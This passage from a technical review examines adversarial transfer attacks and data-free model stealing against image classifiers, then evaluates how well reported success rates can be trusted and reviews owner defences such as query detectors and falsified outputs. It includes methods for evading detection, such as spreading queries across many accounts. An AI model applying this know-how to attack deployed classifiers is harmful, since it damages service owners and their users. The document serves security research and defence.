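| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The robust surrogates were better by 35 points against adversarially trained targets, but by only 6 points against ordinary ones. The two columns are not directly comparable because adversarially trained models are less accurate even on clean images, where they scored between 50% and 72% across all 36 architectures.

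*Defense That Attacks* attributes the advantage to the features the robust models use. In maps of the pixels that most influenced a model's output, a robust DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and background. Disrupting an object's main parts should affect many models.

This seems to conflict with the idea that transfer comes from fragile features, but the budgets may reconcile the two. Training at 2/255 discourages a network from using patterns that a change that small can reverse. The network may still use patterns that survive 2/255 but not 16/255, and other robust networks probably learn the same ones. However, the maps cover only a few models, and *Defense That Attacks* did not measure gradient similarity or vary training strength, which mattered for Malik and colleagues' auto-encoders.

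### How altered training data lowers similarity

Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training lowers gradient similarity because it changes the surrogate's training distribution. For a network, adversarial examples differ somewhat from natural images, so the surrogate learns from different data than the target. More generally, they hypothesize that a surrogate's gradients will be less similar to the target's if it is trained on a sufficiently different distribution than if it is trained on the same one.

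They tested this with four common ways of altering training data:

- Mixup blends two pictures and their labels.
- Cutmix pastes part of one picture into another and mixes the labels.
- Cutout hides part of a picture but keeps its label.
- Label smoothing keeps the picture but gives some probability to the wrong classes.

On CIFAR-10, all four lowered the surrogate's similarity to ordinary targets. Cutout did the least harm, reducing similarity to a VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.103. The other three reduced it to between 0.035 and 0.047. Strong mixup cut the success rate against a ResNet-50 at 8/255 from 79.9% to 31.3%, while strong cutout cut it to 63.9%. Zhang and colleagues infer that changing the labels may do more harm than changing the images. If that also holds for separate datasets, having the wrong classes would hurt transfer more than having somewhat different images, but these experiments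 didn't test that.

A similarity of 0.141 can be useful because an image has so many pixel values that slight agreement adds up. In the earlier linear model, which has 150,528 weights of equal size, a white-box step of 8/255 shifts the score by about 4.7, and random noise shifts it by about 0.01. If a surrogate has the right sign for 57% of the weights and the wrong sign for 43%, the cosine is 0.14, and a step based on it still shifts the score by about 0.66.

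Zhang and colleagues also changed the target's training data. The next table compares an ordinary surrogate with one whose training data was changed in the same way as the target's. All the surrogates are ResNet-18s, all the targets are VGG-16s, and the success rates are for untargeted attacks.

| Target's training | Similarity, ordinary surrogate | Similarity, matching surrogate | Success, ordinary surrogate | Success, matching surrogate |
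|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.135 | 0.140 | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| Cutmix | 0.056 | 0.064 | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.131 | 0.178 | 51.3% | 77.0% |

Matching the target's training raised gradient similarity in every case, as the hypothesis predicts. With mixup, similarity rose fourfold, but transfer success fell by 15 points. Success also fell with cutmix and label smoothing. Mixup and cutmix mostly made CIFAR-10 models less smooth, which could explain their drops. Label smoothing makes models smoother, so its drop is harder to explain.

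Similarity is also a poor predictor of which target is easiest to fool. The ordinary surrogate was only a tenth as similar to the label-smoothed target as to the cutout target, but its attacks succeeded against both at almost the same rate. This is consistent with the formula from Demontis and colleagues, which also depends on the size of the target's gradients.

All of these models were trained on altered versions of CIFAR-10's images and ten classes. The experiments support the idea that changing the training data lowers gradient similarity, but they can't show how much it falls between, for example, a model trained on photographs and one trained on medical scans.

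### How can an inaccurate surrogate compete?

The relation between a surrogate's accuracy and its attack success depends on the surrogates compared. Among Papernot and colleagues' nine digit classifiers, the more accurate surrogates transferred much better. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy and success were only weakly correlated, with correlations from −0.26 to 0.29, but most of their surrogates were highly accurate. We can infer little from such a narrow range of accuracy about surrogates that are wrong most of the time.

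A less accurate surrogate can transfer better. Zhang and colleagues compared an ImageNet vision transformer trained with SAM to a version with standard training. The SAM version was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%), but attacks made with it had an average success rate of 60.6% over six targets, compared with 38.9% for the standard version. SAM may not account for the whole difference, because the standard version was also pre-trained on a larger dataset and used mixup.

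In the most extreme case, *DaST*, the surrogate classified only 25% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, but its adversarial examples fooled a VGG-16 about as often as those from a ResNet-50 trained on the target's data. There are at least three possible explanations.

The surrogate's gradients may be well aligned with the target's even when it labels images incorrectly, because a label depends only on which class has the highest score, while an attack depends on how the scores change with the pixels. For example, suppose the surrogate is a perfect copy of a two-class linear target, except that a large constant has been added to its score. It now gives every image the same label, so it is right only half the time if the classes are equally common. But its weights are the same as the target's, so a sign attack on it works as well as before. A network with ten classes could have a milder version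 of this problem.

*DaST* did not measure gradient alignment, but its surrogate had probably learned something about how the target separates its classes. The surrogate's untargeted BIM attack succeeded about 60% of the time. If those errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would have come up in about 7% of attacks, but when the attack was aimed at a particular class, it succeeded 20% of the time. In Beetham and colleagues' experiments, surrogates whose gradients were closer to the target's also transferred better when the target returned probabilities, but those surrogates were far more accurate than the one in *DaST*.

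Another possibility is that the target was fragile, like the random forests, and would have failed under almost any patterned change. *DaST* has no control for this, such as random noise of the same size or examples computed on an untrained network. Its other results suggest that fragility explains at most part of the transfer. A surrogate of the same architecture trained using only the target's labels produced perturbations of almost the same size, but fooled the target only half as often. A ResNet-18 surrogate also succeeded about half as often, although its perturbations were about 30% larger.

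The ResNet-50 may also have been too easy to beat, since it was not trained on the target's outputs. Zhang and colleagues' results show that the same data can produce a much better surrogate. Their ResNet-18, trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty, fooled a VGG-16 70.1% of the time at 4/255. That budget limits perturbations to a Euclidean size of 0.87, while the ResNet-50's perturbations averaged 1.01 and succeeded 59% of the time. The two experiments used different attacks and separately trained targets, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the ResNet-50 was a weak baseline.

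The weak baseline is therefore the best supported of the three explanations, while the evidence on alignment and fragility is indirect. A direct test would measure the cosine similarity between the inaccurate surrogate's gradients and the target's on real images, and compare it with the ResNet-50's. It would also attack the target with random noise and with adversarial examples made with an untrained network, and train the ResNet-50 on the target's outputs for real images.

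## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

An attack's success rate depends on the target, the surrogate, the perturbation budget and the number of queries, as well as on the method. These settings seldom all match across papers, and researchers often have to reimplement the earlier methods they compare against, so the same method can have very different scores in different papers.

### Three scores for the same method

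DaST is a good example of the problem because many later papers use it as a baseline. The table gives success rates for untargeted BIM on CIFAR-10 when the target returns only labels. The figures come from the original *DaST* paper, Zhang and colleagues' *Towards Efficient Data Free Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2022), and Shi and colleagues' *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025).

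| | *DaST* | Zhang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | not named |
| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 by default |
| Perturbation budget | not given, roughly 7/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Queries | not given for CIFAR-10 | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Success of DaST | 28.42% | 34.43% | 11.94% |
| Success of DFME, adapted to labels | – | 42.07% | 19.54% |
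| Success of Zhang and colleagues' method | – | 99.22% | 55.43% |

The first two scores for DaST are easy to reconcile. *DaST* gives only average perturbation sizes, but its FGSM examples have a Euclidean size of 1.54, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 7/255. So the budgets were similar, but the targets and surrogates differed. In the original experiments with three architectures, changing only the surrogate moved DaST's score by far more than 6 points.

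Shi and colleagues report a success rate for DaST 22 points lower than Zhang and colleagues do, with the same perturbation budget and step size. Shi and colleagues used a smaller query budget, which may explain part of the gap. But DFME, Knockoff Nets and Papernot and colleagues' seed-image attack also score 22 to 23 points lower under BIM, and the drops under FGSM and PGD range from 19 to 25 points. Similar drops across four methods suggest a shared cause, such as a target that is harder to fool.

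The score for Zhang and colleagues' own method fell by 44 points, about twice as much. The query budget can't explain this. Zhang and colleagues report a 98.0% success rate once for 60,000 queries and once for 3.75% of DFME's budget. If DFME's budget was the 4 million queries in their plot, 3.75% is 150,000, exactly what Shi and colleagues allowed. A harder target might account for half of the drop. The rest could come from differences in how Shi and colleagues ran the method, but neither paper has enough information to confirm this.

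Shi and colleagues' attack has a higher success rate than Zhang and colleagues' older method in Shi and colleagues' comparison, but a lower one than Zhang and colleagues originally reported. When the target returns only labels, Shi and colleagues report 70.79% for their attack and 55.43% for the older method, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 98.0% for the older method with the same number of queries or fewer. When the target returns probabilities, Shi and colleagues' attack reaches 98.68%, which is 42 points above their score for the older method but slightly below the 99.32% that Zhang and colleagues report with 250,000 queries.

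DaST's success rates on MNIST also differ between papers. *DaST* reports 64.61% for label-only BIM, while Zhang and colleagues obtained 38.58% with 10 million queries. They let each pixel value change by at most 32/255, which caps a perturbation's Euclidean norm at 3.51, while those in *DaST* averaged 4.82. Smaller perturbations should lower every success rate, but DaST's rate under PGD rose from 23.22% to 36.12%, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the target or the attack's settings.

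Access to probabilities also helped DaST much less in the later comparisons than in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, which suggests that it barely trained in them. Its success rose from 28.42% to 59.71% in the original experiment, but only from 34.43% to 34.75% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison and from 11.94% to 12.53% in Shi and colleagues'. A surrogate that is learning from the target's answers should improve when those answers are more informative. The 34% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison may therefore be close to what an untrained network would achieve, but neither comparison includes one as a control.

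### What counts as a success

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveys 20 black-box attacks and examines when two success rates can be compared. It checks whether a success requires a wrong answer from the target, a limited number of queries and a limited perturbation. For example, it cites success rates of 92.2% for the Square attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. The Square attack had to keep its perturbations below a fixed size and ZO-ADMM did not, so the higher rate doesn't show that ZO-ADMM is stronger.

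These three conditions are not enough to compare surrogate attacks, because two scores can match on all of them and still come from very different experiments. The query condition covers only the queries needed for each adversarial example. DaST uses none at that stage, so its millions of training queries aren't counted. The conditions also leave out the target's architecture, the surrogate's architecture and the attacker's data.

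The number of test images may differ even within one table. All 12 success rates that Zhang and colleagues report for their own method on CIFAR-10 correspond to a whole number of images out of 1,024 (99.22%, for example, is 1,016 out of 1,024), which suggests that they tested it on 1,024 images. Most of the rates for the other methods don't fit this pattern, so they may come from a different number of images or from averages over several runs. Randomly choosing a different set of 1,024 images would typically move a rate of 34% by about 1.5 percentage points, far too little to explain the gaps between papers.

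Success rates can also be copied incorrectly from one paper to another. Mahmood and Rathbun list four success rates for DaST on MNIST as untargeted, but two of them, 29.18% and 57.22%, are for targeted attacks. A reader who took 29.18% as DaST's label-only success rate would underestimate it by more than half.

### Choosing a surrogate with real images

Training runs produce many versions of a surrogate, and an attacker has to pick one. The stopping rule in *DaST* relies on real test images. Measuring attack success also takes queries, since it requires sending the adversarial examples to the target.

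Testing adversarial examples on the target after every epoch can take more queries than the training itself. Zhang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with a budget of 250,000 queries. Testing 1,000 examples after each epoch would take another 400,000.

Reporting only the best version of a surrogate from different points in training also inflates the success rate. Suppose the success rates of ten versions vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the ten will average nearly 58%, but that figure applies to an attacker who can test all ten against the target.

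High agreement between the surrogate and the target on generated images can mislead an attacker who has no test images. DFME's surrogate agreed almost perfectly with its target on such images, but its accuracy on real ones stayed low. Accuracy on real images can mislead too. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy and attack success rose together as the number of queries grew, but not during pre-training.

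How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to disguise 1,000 pictures can use them as test images, although testing them exposes the attack to the target's owner. An attacker with only one picture and one attempt can't run such tests before making the choice.

### Unstable training and random seeds

DaST's training on CIFAR-10 is unstable. The better of the two runs logged on its code page reached an 80% success rate, well above the published 59.71%, but the figures may not be comparable because the developers call the success rate computed during training a rough estimate. The code also offers two generator designs, and the developers advise trying both because they can't say which is better. An attacker would need real images to make that choice as well.

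To reproduce the CIFAR-10 result with the code, users have to supply their own target and change the generator, which can lead to differences between papers. Kaede Shiohara tried to reproduce DaST, and Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE without its code. Both attempts fell well short of the published results. Unreleased code also keeps some methods out of comparisons, and Shi and colleagues left out three recent methods partly for this reason.

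Even when training succeeds, the random starting weights affect which adversarial examples transfer. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) used CIFAR-10 to train 102 VGG-19 networks that differed only in those weights, with two serving as surrogates and 100 as targets. They made 10,000 adversarial examples for each surrogate, using the same settings, and compared the outcomes pair by pair.

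The two surrogates gave the same untargeted outcome 80% of the time, but much of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target. Without those examples, agreement fell from 80% to 27% for untargeted attacks and from 82% to 14% for targeted attacks. For example, suppose both surrogates fail in 73 of 100 cases, both succeed in 7, and only one succeeds in the other 20. They agree in 80% of all cases, but in only 7 of the 27 where at least one succeeds.

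Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is a poor tool for attackers who must not fail. In their example, even an 80% chance of success is too low for someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system. The argument applies less to an attacker who can try again, such as someone uploading pictures to a website. But a second attempt with the same picture may not help much, because success varied much more between pictures than between different perturbations of one picture.

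Their experiment may exaggerate the effect of the starting weights. It used adversarial examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where small differences between networks matter most, while BIM usually pushes an image further. Two surrogates can also have similar overall success rates but fool the target on different pictures. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a published average would change with a new seed.

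The main tables in the three papers on DaST don't show how much success rates vary between runs. Shi and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds but did not report the spread, and the other two papers give single numbers. This omission matters most for small differences, such as the 2 to 6 points that each part of Zhang and colleagues' method appears to add.

### Rivals with less information

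Suya and colleagues found that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that have less information. In one case, when they gave the older attack access to surrogate models too, the newer attack no longer outperformed it. They also objected to giving every attack the same number of iterations, because an iteration takes much longer in some attacks than in others. When they allowed equal running time instead, some attacks completed more iterations and succeeded more often.

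Comparisons between data-free methods have similar problems. Shi and colleagues gave every method the same number of queries, but only their own surrogate started with pre-training on 200,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion. Starting the earlier methods from the same pre-trained surrogate would show how much of the lead comes from the pictures and how much from the rest of the method.

DFME was at a different disadvantage because its developers designed it for targets that return probabilities. Zhang and colleagues built the label-only version themselves, using DaST's framework, so its low score is weak evidence of how well the best possible label-only version of DFME would perform.

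The scores for Knockoff Nets are even harder to interpret. Orekondy and colleagues copied targets well with 60,000 photographs, but Shi and colleagues report a success rate of only 9.47% for the method after 150,000 queries. The result depends heavily on which images are used as queries, and neither later paper identifies them in its description of the experiments.

*DST* uses ResNet-34 as the surrogate for every method, which removes one difference between them but does not guarantee a fair test. DaST's success on CIFAR-10 ranged from 32% to 93% across three surrogates, so a fixed choice may suit one method much better than another. Testing each method with several surrogates would be more informative.

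Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark uses one protocol for many transfer attacks, but it computes the attacks on ordinary ImageNet models. A benchmark for surrogates trained without the target's data would also have to fix the query budget, the images the attacker has, and the rule for choosing which version of the surrogate to use.

### When does a surrogate save queries?

An attacker who can query the target can also use a direct attack, such as the boundary attack, which needs no surrogate but takes new queries for every picture. If training a surrogate takes T queries and a direct attack takes q queries per picture, the two cost the same at

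N = T / q

pictures. If the surrogate's examples succeed with probability s and the direct attack with probability p, the number of pictures at which both cost the same per success is

N = (T / q) · (p / s)

The table applies this to attacks on targets that return only labels. The boundary attack's figure of 670.54 queries per picture comes from *DaST*. Mahmood and Rathbun list RayS, a newer direct attack, with a 99.8% success rate on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

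| Surrogate attack | Training queries | Direct attack, queries per picture | Equal cost at | Equal cost per success at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST, Azure digits | 20,000,000 | boundary attack, 670.54 | 29,800 pictures | 30,300 pictures |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, Azure digits | 9,200 | boundary attack, 670.54 | 14 pictures | 14 pictures |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, CIFAR-10 | 250,000 | RayS, 792.8 | 315 pictures | 317 pictures |
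| Shi and colleagues' method, CIFAR-10 | 150,000 | RayS, 792.8 | 189 pictures | 267 pictures |

In all four cases, an attacker with one picture to disguise would therefore use fewer queries by attacking the target directly. With a few hundred pictures, the more recent surrogates begin to need fewer queries overall, provided that their reported success rates are accurate.

The calculation ignores perturbation size. On the Azure model, DaST and the boundary attack used perturbations of nearly equal size (4.72 and 4.69). Zhang and colleagues limit perturbations to 3.51, and the boundary attack would need more queries to get down to that size. In a fairer comparison, the surrogate and direct attacks would therefore use the same total number of queries at fewer than 14 pictures. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets match closely, but the direct and surrogate attacks had different targets.

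The query comparison also ignores the queries an attacker uses for tuning, testing and failed runs. Reported query counts generally describe one successful run. If half of all training runs collapsed, DaST would need twice as many queries on average, and the break-even point would be about 60,000 pictures.

Direct attacks can need far fewer queries when the attacker can see the target's probabilities. Mahmood and Rathbun list the Square attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 as averaging 73 queries per picture and succeeding 100% of the time at a perturbation budget of 0.05. They also observe that the best direct attacks succeed more often than the transfer attacks in their survey. One of those transfer attacks reached only 74.1% on CIFAR-10, even though it could use the target's training data. Zhang and colleagues reported 99.22% a year later, which would close that gap if others could reproduce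 it.

Besides query counts, it matters that a trained surrogate lets the attacker prepare an example in advance and submit it only once. Suya and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks, which start from a surrogate's adversarial example and refine it with queries to the target.

### Small images and a tutorial model

Most of the evidence on generator-based attacks comes from very small images. A CIFAR image has about 2% as many pixels as a 224 by 224 image. Shi and colleagues trained surrogates on larger images from subsets of ImageNet but report transfer results only for the two CIFAR datasets.

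We can't tell from the results on small images whether larger images would help or hurt the attacker. With more pixel values, many tiny changes can add up to a larger effect, but an untrained generator also has a much larger space to search.

The Azure experiments look closer to practice, but their target, a tutorial model, may have been very small. The current version of Azure's tutorial uses a logistic regression that trains in about two minutes and runs on one processor with 1 GB of memory. For each of the ten digits, it has 784 weights (one per pixel) and one constant, for a total of 7,850 parameters. If the 2020 version was the same, DaST used about 2,500 queries per parameter.

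The DaST researchers also deployed the target model themselves, so no outside owner could notice or block the attack. Their code page includes a downloaded copy of the model, which lets users repeat the attack without a web service. Mao and colleagues' gradient-based attacks had far lower success rates on commercial services.

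## What can the owner of a target model do?

In most of the experiments so far, the target's owner did not try to stop the attack. The owner of a real service can refuse suspicious queries, alter the answers, or train the target so that it is harder to copy or to fool. Researchers developed most of these defences to prevent theft of the model, so they usually measure how accurate the attacker's copy is and rarely check whether its adversarial examples still transfer. A copy's accuracy is an unreliable guide to transfer, so a defence that makes the copy less accurate may do less to stop the attack.

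### Detecting the queries

*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector that compares each client's queries with one another. For every new picture, it computes the distance to the nearest stored picture that the target put in the same class. With ordinary pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The seed-image attack of Papernot and colleagues produces many nearly equal distances, because it makes each new picture by changing an old one by a fixed amount. Once a client has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA runs the Shapiro–Wilk test on them. The test's result, W, is close to 1 for a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold.

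*PRADA* also measures transfer, which is unusual for work on defences. The table shows the estimated transfer rates an attacker would have achieved if the owner had blocked the account at the first alarm. The improved attack takes steps towards randomly chosen classes. All rates are for targeted attacks with a large perturbation budget of 64/255.

| Target | Attack | Queries before alarm | Success if blocked | Success with about 100,000 queries |
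|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Seed images | 120 | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| MNIST | Improved version | 130 | 6.5% | 39.3% |
| Traffic signs | Seed images | 430 | 2.4% | 41.1% |
| Traffic signs | Improved version | 440 | 16.9% | 84.8% |

Blocking would have come too late to stop untargeted attacks on the traffic-sign model. With only five real pictures per class, or 215 queries, the surrogate's untargeted examples already succeeded 91% of the time. However, those pictures came from the target's own dataset, and an attacker without the training data may not have pictures as good.

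PRADA raised no false alarms on MNIST. On traffic signs, the threshold that caught the improved attack gave false alarms in 0.1% of batches of 50 queries, but this figure excludes clients who sent successive photographs of the same sign, as a self-driving car might, and these clients triggered many false alarms. An attacker can evade PRADA by spreading queries over many accounts or by adding harmless queries, which multiplied the number of queries by roughly 4 to 11.

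Results conflict on how well PRADA detects attacks that use generated queries. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 generated digits. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that PRADA flagged 30% of DFME's batches on CIFAR-10, but also 36% of batches from honest users.

FDINet detects suspicious queries using the target's internal features. The owner picks typical training images of each class as anchors. For each query, FDINet measures the distance between the query's features and those of each anchor in the predicted class, at five layers of the target. With 100 anchors per class, this gives 500 distances, which a small classifier uses to label the query normal or suspicious. FDINet raises an alarm if too many queries in a batch are labeled suspicious.

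On CIFAR-10, with batches of 50 queries, FDINet detected DFME 100% of the time and DaST 98% of the time, with false-alarm rates below 2%. It detected Knockoff Nets, which sends real photographs, 80% of the time with 4% false alarms. The 80% figure may be inflated, because the detector's examples of suspicious images came from the same collection as the attacker's photographs. The DaST result is also weak evidence, because that surrogate had the right class among its top three only 35% of the time, compared with 30% for guessing. Yao and colleagues did not measure transfer.

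When an attacker adjusted the photographs so that their internal representations resembled those of the target's training data, detection of Knockoff Nets fell to between 32% and 51%. This adjustment required some of the target's own training images. Detection of the generator-based attacks remained near 100%.

### Why generated images stand out

The loss for a generator that starts untrained rewards disagreement or an even spread of classes, not realism, so the generator can produce textures that no camera would. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) uses this lack of realism to judge each query by itself, without knowing who sent it.

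FlowGuard trains a network on legitimate data to turn random noise gradually into realistic samples. The process is reversible, so it can run a query x backwards to its starting noise z₀ and calculate

log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − C

where p₀ is the density of the noise and C corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space along the way. FlowGuard blocks the query if log p(x) is below a threshold. In a sample of ten queries, five CIFAR-10 photographs scored between 8,479 and 16,886, while five images from MAZE scored around −1,400. The threshold was 5,000.

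FlowGuard is meant to protect intrusion detection systems in energy networks, but Schwarzer and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10, with one run per condition. They compared the detectors on 200 attack queries and 200 benign ones, first with the attack coming from one client and then with it spread over 100.

| Attack | Detector | Detected, one client | Detected, 100 clients | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
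| MAZE | PRADA | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MAZE | FDINet | 54.5% | 50.0% | 53% |
| MAZE | FlowGuard | 96.5% | 96.5% | 17% |
| DisGUIDE | PRADA | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DisGUIDE | FDINet | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| DisGUIDE | FlowGuard | 100% | 100% | 17% |

The test with 100 clients puts PRADA at a disadvantage because each client sent an average of two attack queries, and PRADA doesn't start testing until it has more than 100. An attacker who spread 10 million queries over 100 accounts would send 100,000 from each. FDINet's false-alarm rate is far higher here than in its own paper, perhaps because the rates in this table are for single queries instead of batches.

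FlowGuard's main drawback is that it would reject about one in six legitimate queries. A lower threshold could reduce these rejections and still block most DisGUIDE queries, because FlowGuard separated DisGUIDE's images almost perfectly from real ones, but it would let more MAZE queries through. Schwarzer and colleagues add that an attacker might narrow the gap between generated and real images by training the generator to produce images to which FlowGuard assigns a high likelihood. They did not test transfer attacks.

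Realistic images from a diffusion model would probably weaken the signal, though neither Yao and colleagues nor Schwarzer and colleagues tested them. The closest evidence is FDINet's lower detection rate for real photographs. The effect should depend on the target. A generated picture of a cat resembles the usual inputs to a classifier of everyday objects, but the generic landscapes that Stable Diffusion produces for satellite classes might still be detectable. Methods that train their generator to imitate reference photographs, such as DFMS-HL, may also be harder to detect than MAZE.

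### Changing the answers

The simplest change is to return only the top label. Honest users then lose the confidence scores, which a doctor, for example, might need to decide whether to order another test. *PRADA* compares attacks with and without the probabilities, using 50 real pictures per class. Hiding the probabilities lowered the surrogate's agreement with the target by at most 3 percentage points, but it lowered untargeted transfer on MNIST from 65% to 48%, so measuring agreement alone would have missed most of the benefit. The protection is far from complete, because several label-only attacks described earlier still succeed more than 90% of the time.

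Other defences return probabilities but falsify them. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, choose false probabilities that push the surrogate's training in the wrong direction. If u is the weight update that the true answer would cause and a is the update from the false answer, the defence maximises

‖a/‖a‖ − u/‖u‖‖² = 2(1 − cos(a, u))

subject to a limit on how much the probabilities may change. The owner can't see the surrogate, so a randomly initialised network stands in for it. The defence finds the single class whose label would mislead that network most, and mixes it into the true answer.

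Suppose the true answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the third class would be the most misleading. A mixture of 70% true answer and 30% third class gives (0.49, 0.14, 0.37), which keeps the top label. An equal mixture gives (0.35, 0.10, 0.55), so an honest user would get the wrong class.

On a classifier of 200 bird species, this defence cut the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 65.1% to 41.9% and lowered the target's own accuracy by about 2 points. It works less well if the attacker discards the probabilities and trains on the top labels alone. On CIFAR-10, the copy then lost only about 9 points, and a version of the defence that never changes the top label gave almost no protection. *D-ADD* (2025) draws the same conclusion about label-preserving defences in general.

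*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) addresses attackers who know the defence and try to reconstruct the true probabilities. Their best reconstruction is the average of all the true answers that could have led to the false one. One version of ModelGuard therefore chooses false answers that leave as much uncertainty as possible about the true ones. Tang and colleagues report that ModelGuard balances protection and usefulness better than earlier defences. Honest users always get the correct top label, but attackers do too, so ModelGuard adds no protection against label-only attacks. It is designed to make the copy's predictions less accurate, not to prevent transfer.

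Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, falsify answers only for unusual inputs. They train a second network f̂ to give wrong answers and blend it with the target f:

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(1000 · (m − τ)))

Here m is the target's highest probability for x and τ is a threshold. If τ is 0.9, the defence returns the true answer for a picture that the target classifies with 95% confidence and the false answer for a picture at 60%. Since the false answer usually has a different top label, this defence can also mislead an attacker who sees only labels.

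On a set of 17 flower species, Adaptive Misinformation reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. Both defences lowered the target's own accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. *Black-Box Dissector* tested Adaptive Misinformation on CIFAR-10 at three increasing strengths, which lowered the target's accuracy from 91.56% to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14%, respectively.

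These averages don't show that the deliberately wrong answers go to users whose pictures are hard for the target to classify, such as scans of a rare disease. The defence may also miss attackers whose images produce confident answers, as Micaelli and Storkey's generated images did. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested it only against attacks that used seed images or public photographs, and measured only the accuracy of the copy.

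### Training a target that is harder to copy

An owner can also build the defence into the target's weights. MeCo, a 2023 method against data-free copying, trains the target to tolerate random changes to its inputs. These changes disturb the gradient estimates that attacks such as DFME and MAZE rely on. *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking* (Wang, Wu and Huang, 2024) objects that defensive training takes a lot of computation because the owner has to retrain the target.

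Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025), in *DivQAT*, add the defence to a step that many owners already carry out. To run a network on a phone, developers often quantize it, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers, and then train it further to recover accuracy. DivQAT changes the loss in this stage to

L = cross-entropy − α · D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the quantized network's probabilities and the original's. The first term keeps the labels correct, while the second pushes the probabilities away from the original ones. The table compares the accuracy of the target and its copies under ordinary quantized training and under DivQAT.

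| Dataset | Target | Copy by Knockoff Nets | Copy by DFME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% → 80.0% | 79.6% → 76.5% | 51.3% → 30.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.7% → 57.6% | 41.5% → 34.7% | 14.0% → 4.3% |
| SVHN | 94.2% → 90.7% | 90.8% → 79.0% | 93.4% → 15.9% |

DivQAT made DFME, which depends on small changes in the probabilities, much less effective. Against Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, the target lost more accuracy than the copy did. Khaled and colleagues put the target's largest loss at 3.66 points, but they measure it relative to the network before quantization. Relative to ordinary quantized training, the loss reaches 6 points. They also say DivQAT may not work against label-only attacks, and did not test transfer.

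### Attackers who send no queries

An attacker who uses a public model or trains a surrogate on a few collected images sends the target only the finished adversarial example, so the owner has no earlier queries to inspect and no answers to falsify. FlowGuard could in principle examine that example, but Schwarzer and colleagues tested it only on queries used to copy a model. Adaptive Misinformation might even help the attacker, because it supplies a wrong label if the adversarial example lowers the target's confidence enough.

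Adversarial training still applies, because it makes the target harder to fool wherever the example comes from. The owner looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of max over δ of J(x + δ, y)

where J is the target's loss and δ is any perturbation within the budget. A perturbation computed on a surrogate is one of those the inner maximum covers, so it can't raise the loss further than the worst case does. In the terms of Demontis and colleagues, defences against copying try to lower the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients, while adversarial training mainly reduces the size of the target's own gradient.

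Adversarial training gives no assurance of robustness to perturbations larger than those used in training, or on unfamiliar images and classes. *Defense That Attacks* tested attacks with a much larger perturbation budget than the one used in training. Adversarially trained targets kept more accuracy than ordinary targets when the attacks came from ordinary surrogates, but less when they came from adversarially trained surrogates. Adversarially trained targets are also less accurate on clean images, which affects every honest user.

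The owner can also make it harder for an attacker to find a good surrogate. *PRADA* tested 20 pairs of surrogate and target with different architectures and found worse transfer in 19 of them than when the architectures matched. Keeping the architecture secret should help, although the attacker in this experiment could query the target. Starting weights may matter more. Training from scratch instead of building on a public encoder, if the owner can afford it, avoids giving the attacker a model closely related to the target.
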